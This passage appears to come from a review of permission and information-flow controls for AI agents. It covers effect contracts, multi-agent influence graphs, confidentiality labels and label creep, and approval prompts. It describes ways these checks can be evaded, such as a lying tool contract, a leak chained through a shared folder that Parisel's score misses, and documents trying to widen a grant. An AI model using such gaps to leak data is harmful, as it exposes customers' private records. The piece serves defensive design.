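Wei and Xiong's proposal, from November 2026, changes what the user grants. Instead of a list of tools, a task receives a set of effects, each with an action, a resource and, where they matter, recipients and an amount. For Maya's brochure, the set *C* might contain:

- read the customer records
- disclose regional totals to the agency
- disclose the full report to Tom

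Every call *c* has an effect contract *κ*(*c*), a signed list of everything the call could do with its arguments. The host allows the call only if *κ*(*c*) ⊆ *C*. Mailing customer rows to the agency would have the effect "disclose customer records to the agency", which isn't in *C*, so the host refuses the call. If a service can't determine what particular arguments will do, its contract has to list everything the function might do, and the host will usually refuse that call too.

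The mail service can't tell whether a message contains totals or customer rows, so the host still needs labels to work out the effect. Wei and Xiong include them in the model, along with delegation and the shared ledger. They prove five results, each under stated assumptions:

| Result | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| An agent can't delegate more authority than it holds | Grants and credentials carry valid signatures, and every effect passes a check that can read them |
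| Text in documents can't widen the grant | Grants and contracts arrive through a signed channel that documents can't write to, and every effect passes a check |
| Every effect that occurs is in the grant | As above, and each contract lists everything its call can do |
| Agents together can't exceed a shared budget | The ledger reserves amounts in one step, recognises retries and refuses purchases when it is unavailable |
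| No restriction gets lost between one check and the next | Every effect passes the checks, and the protocols between them carry labels and restrictions unchanged |

The proofs are short because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. They are mainly useful for working out what engineers have to build. The second result also requires contracts to be truthful, although the paper lists that assumption mainly for the third. For example, if `send_mail` secretly copies its developer, the host can approve a call that does something the grant doesn't allow.

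The assumption behind the fifth result doesn't hold today because neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has standard fields for these labels. Wei and Xiong have not measured a deployed system. They propose six metrics for doing so, including the share of granted effects that a task uses, but they have not validated these at scale or estimated the overhead of running the machinery.

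Even a perfect implementation would check only whether each disclosure is in the set. If the grant lets the agency receive both a list of customer towns and a list of order sizes, the agency may be able to match the two and identify a customer. Reader labels have the same weakness, because the agency is allowed to read both lists.

### Permissions spread across several agents

The calls that together cause a leak can also come from different agents. Suppose a reporting agent reads the customer records and writes to a shared folder, while a newsletter agent reads that folder and mails the agency. Neither agent could leak the records alone, so reviewing each agent's permissions separately would not reveal the problem.

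Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes looking for such chains before anyone runs the agents. The method, published in July, draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read, or if the two can communicate directly. It keeps only arrows whose score reaches a threshold that the company chooses. The score depends on how far apart the agents' resources are in the organisation:

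distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0, and *F* ranges from 1 to 2 depending on sensitivity. Resources in two different departments are therefore at least 0.5 apart. If they share a department but no smaller unit, they are at least 0.125 apart. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

By these definitions, the method can miss the newsletter leak. For agents that meet through a shared resource, the score is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. It doesn't count the permissions to read customer records and send mail. If the reporting agent writes only to the shared folder and the newsletter agent reads only from it, the score is zero, and any threshold above zero removes the arrow. Parisel leaves the shared resource to local access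 controls. If the agents could also message each other directly, the score would cover all their permissions, and the arrow would probably stay.

A company could set the threshold to zero and review every arrow, but many would be harmless, because an arrow shows only that influence is possible, not that any data has moved. Labels can follow the data while the agents run, provided that agents keep the labels attached when they pass data on. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that call other agents as tools, on the principle that data must not become more trusted when it passes from one agent to another. It doesn't yet cover agents that communicate through shared storage, like the folder in this example.

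### What labels cost

Labels tend to accumulate, a problem known as label creep. Once the assistant has read the customer records, a strict system restricts everything the assistant writes afterwards, including a note to the agency about a meeting time. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents connected in different ways. Labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to the one that needed it, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. Dividing the work among more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

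No arrangement of connections prevented label creep, even one that matched the task exactly. The simulation used no language models and counted every call with a sensitive label as a loss. That count overstates the harm, since a labelled message to Tom would still go through. But the result supports the researchers' conclusion that a system needs some safe way to remove labels.

Software can try to keep only the labels that matter by estimating which inputs influenced an output, as *Sightline* (2026) does. On AgentDojo, with the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. A company that uses it gets fewer wrong refusals but gives up a guarantee.

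Someone also has to label the sources and describe the tools correctly. If the company forgets to restrict the customer table, the rows can go to anyone. APPA lets people do this work more gradually by marking data from an undescribed tool as "unknown". The agent can keep using that data until a sensitive call depends on the missing label. APPA then refuses the call unless an approved rule supplies the label. Wei and Xiong want each service's operator, or an auditor it authorises, to sign a contract for every version, but someone who stole the signing key could still issue a false contract.

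People have to decide when to allow exceptions. Prudentia asks users about individual calls instead of letting them remove a confidentiality label from data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. Its security then depends on their answers, and few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command.

For a routine disclosure like the brochure, the company could decide once, by writing a fixed function that returns only regional totals and approving the agency to read the results. Maya would then need no monthly approval, and the customer rows would stay restricted. Whoever writes the function has to watch for small regions, because the total for a region with only one customer is that customer's bill.
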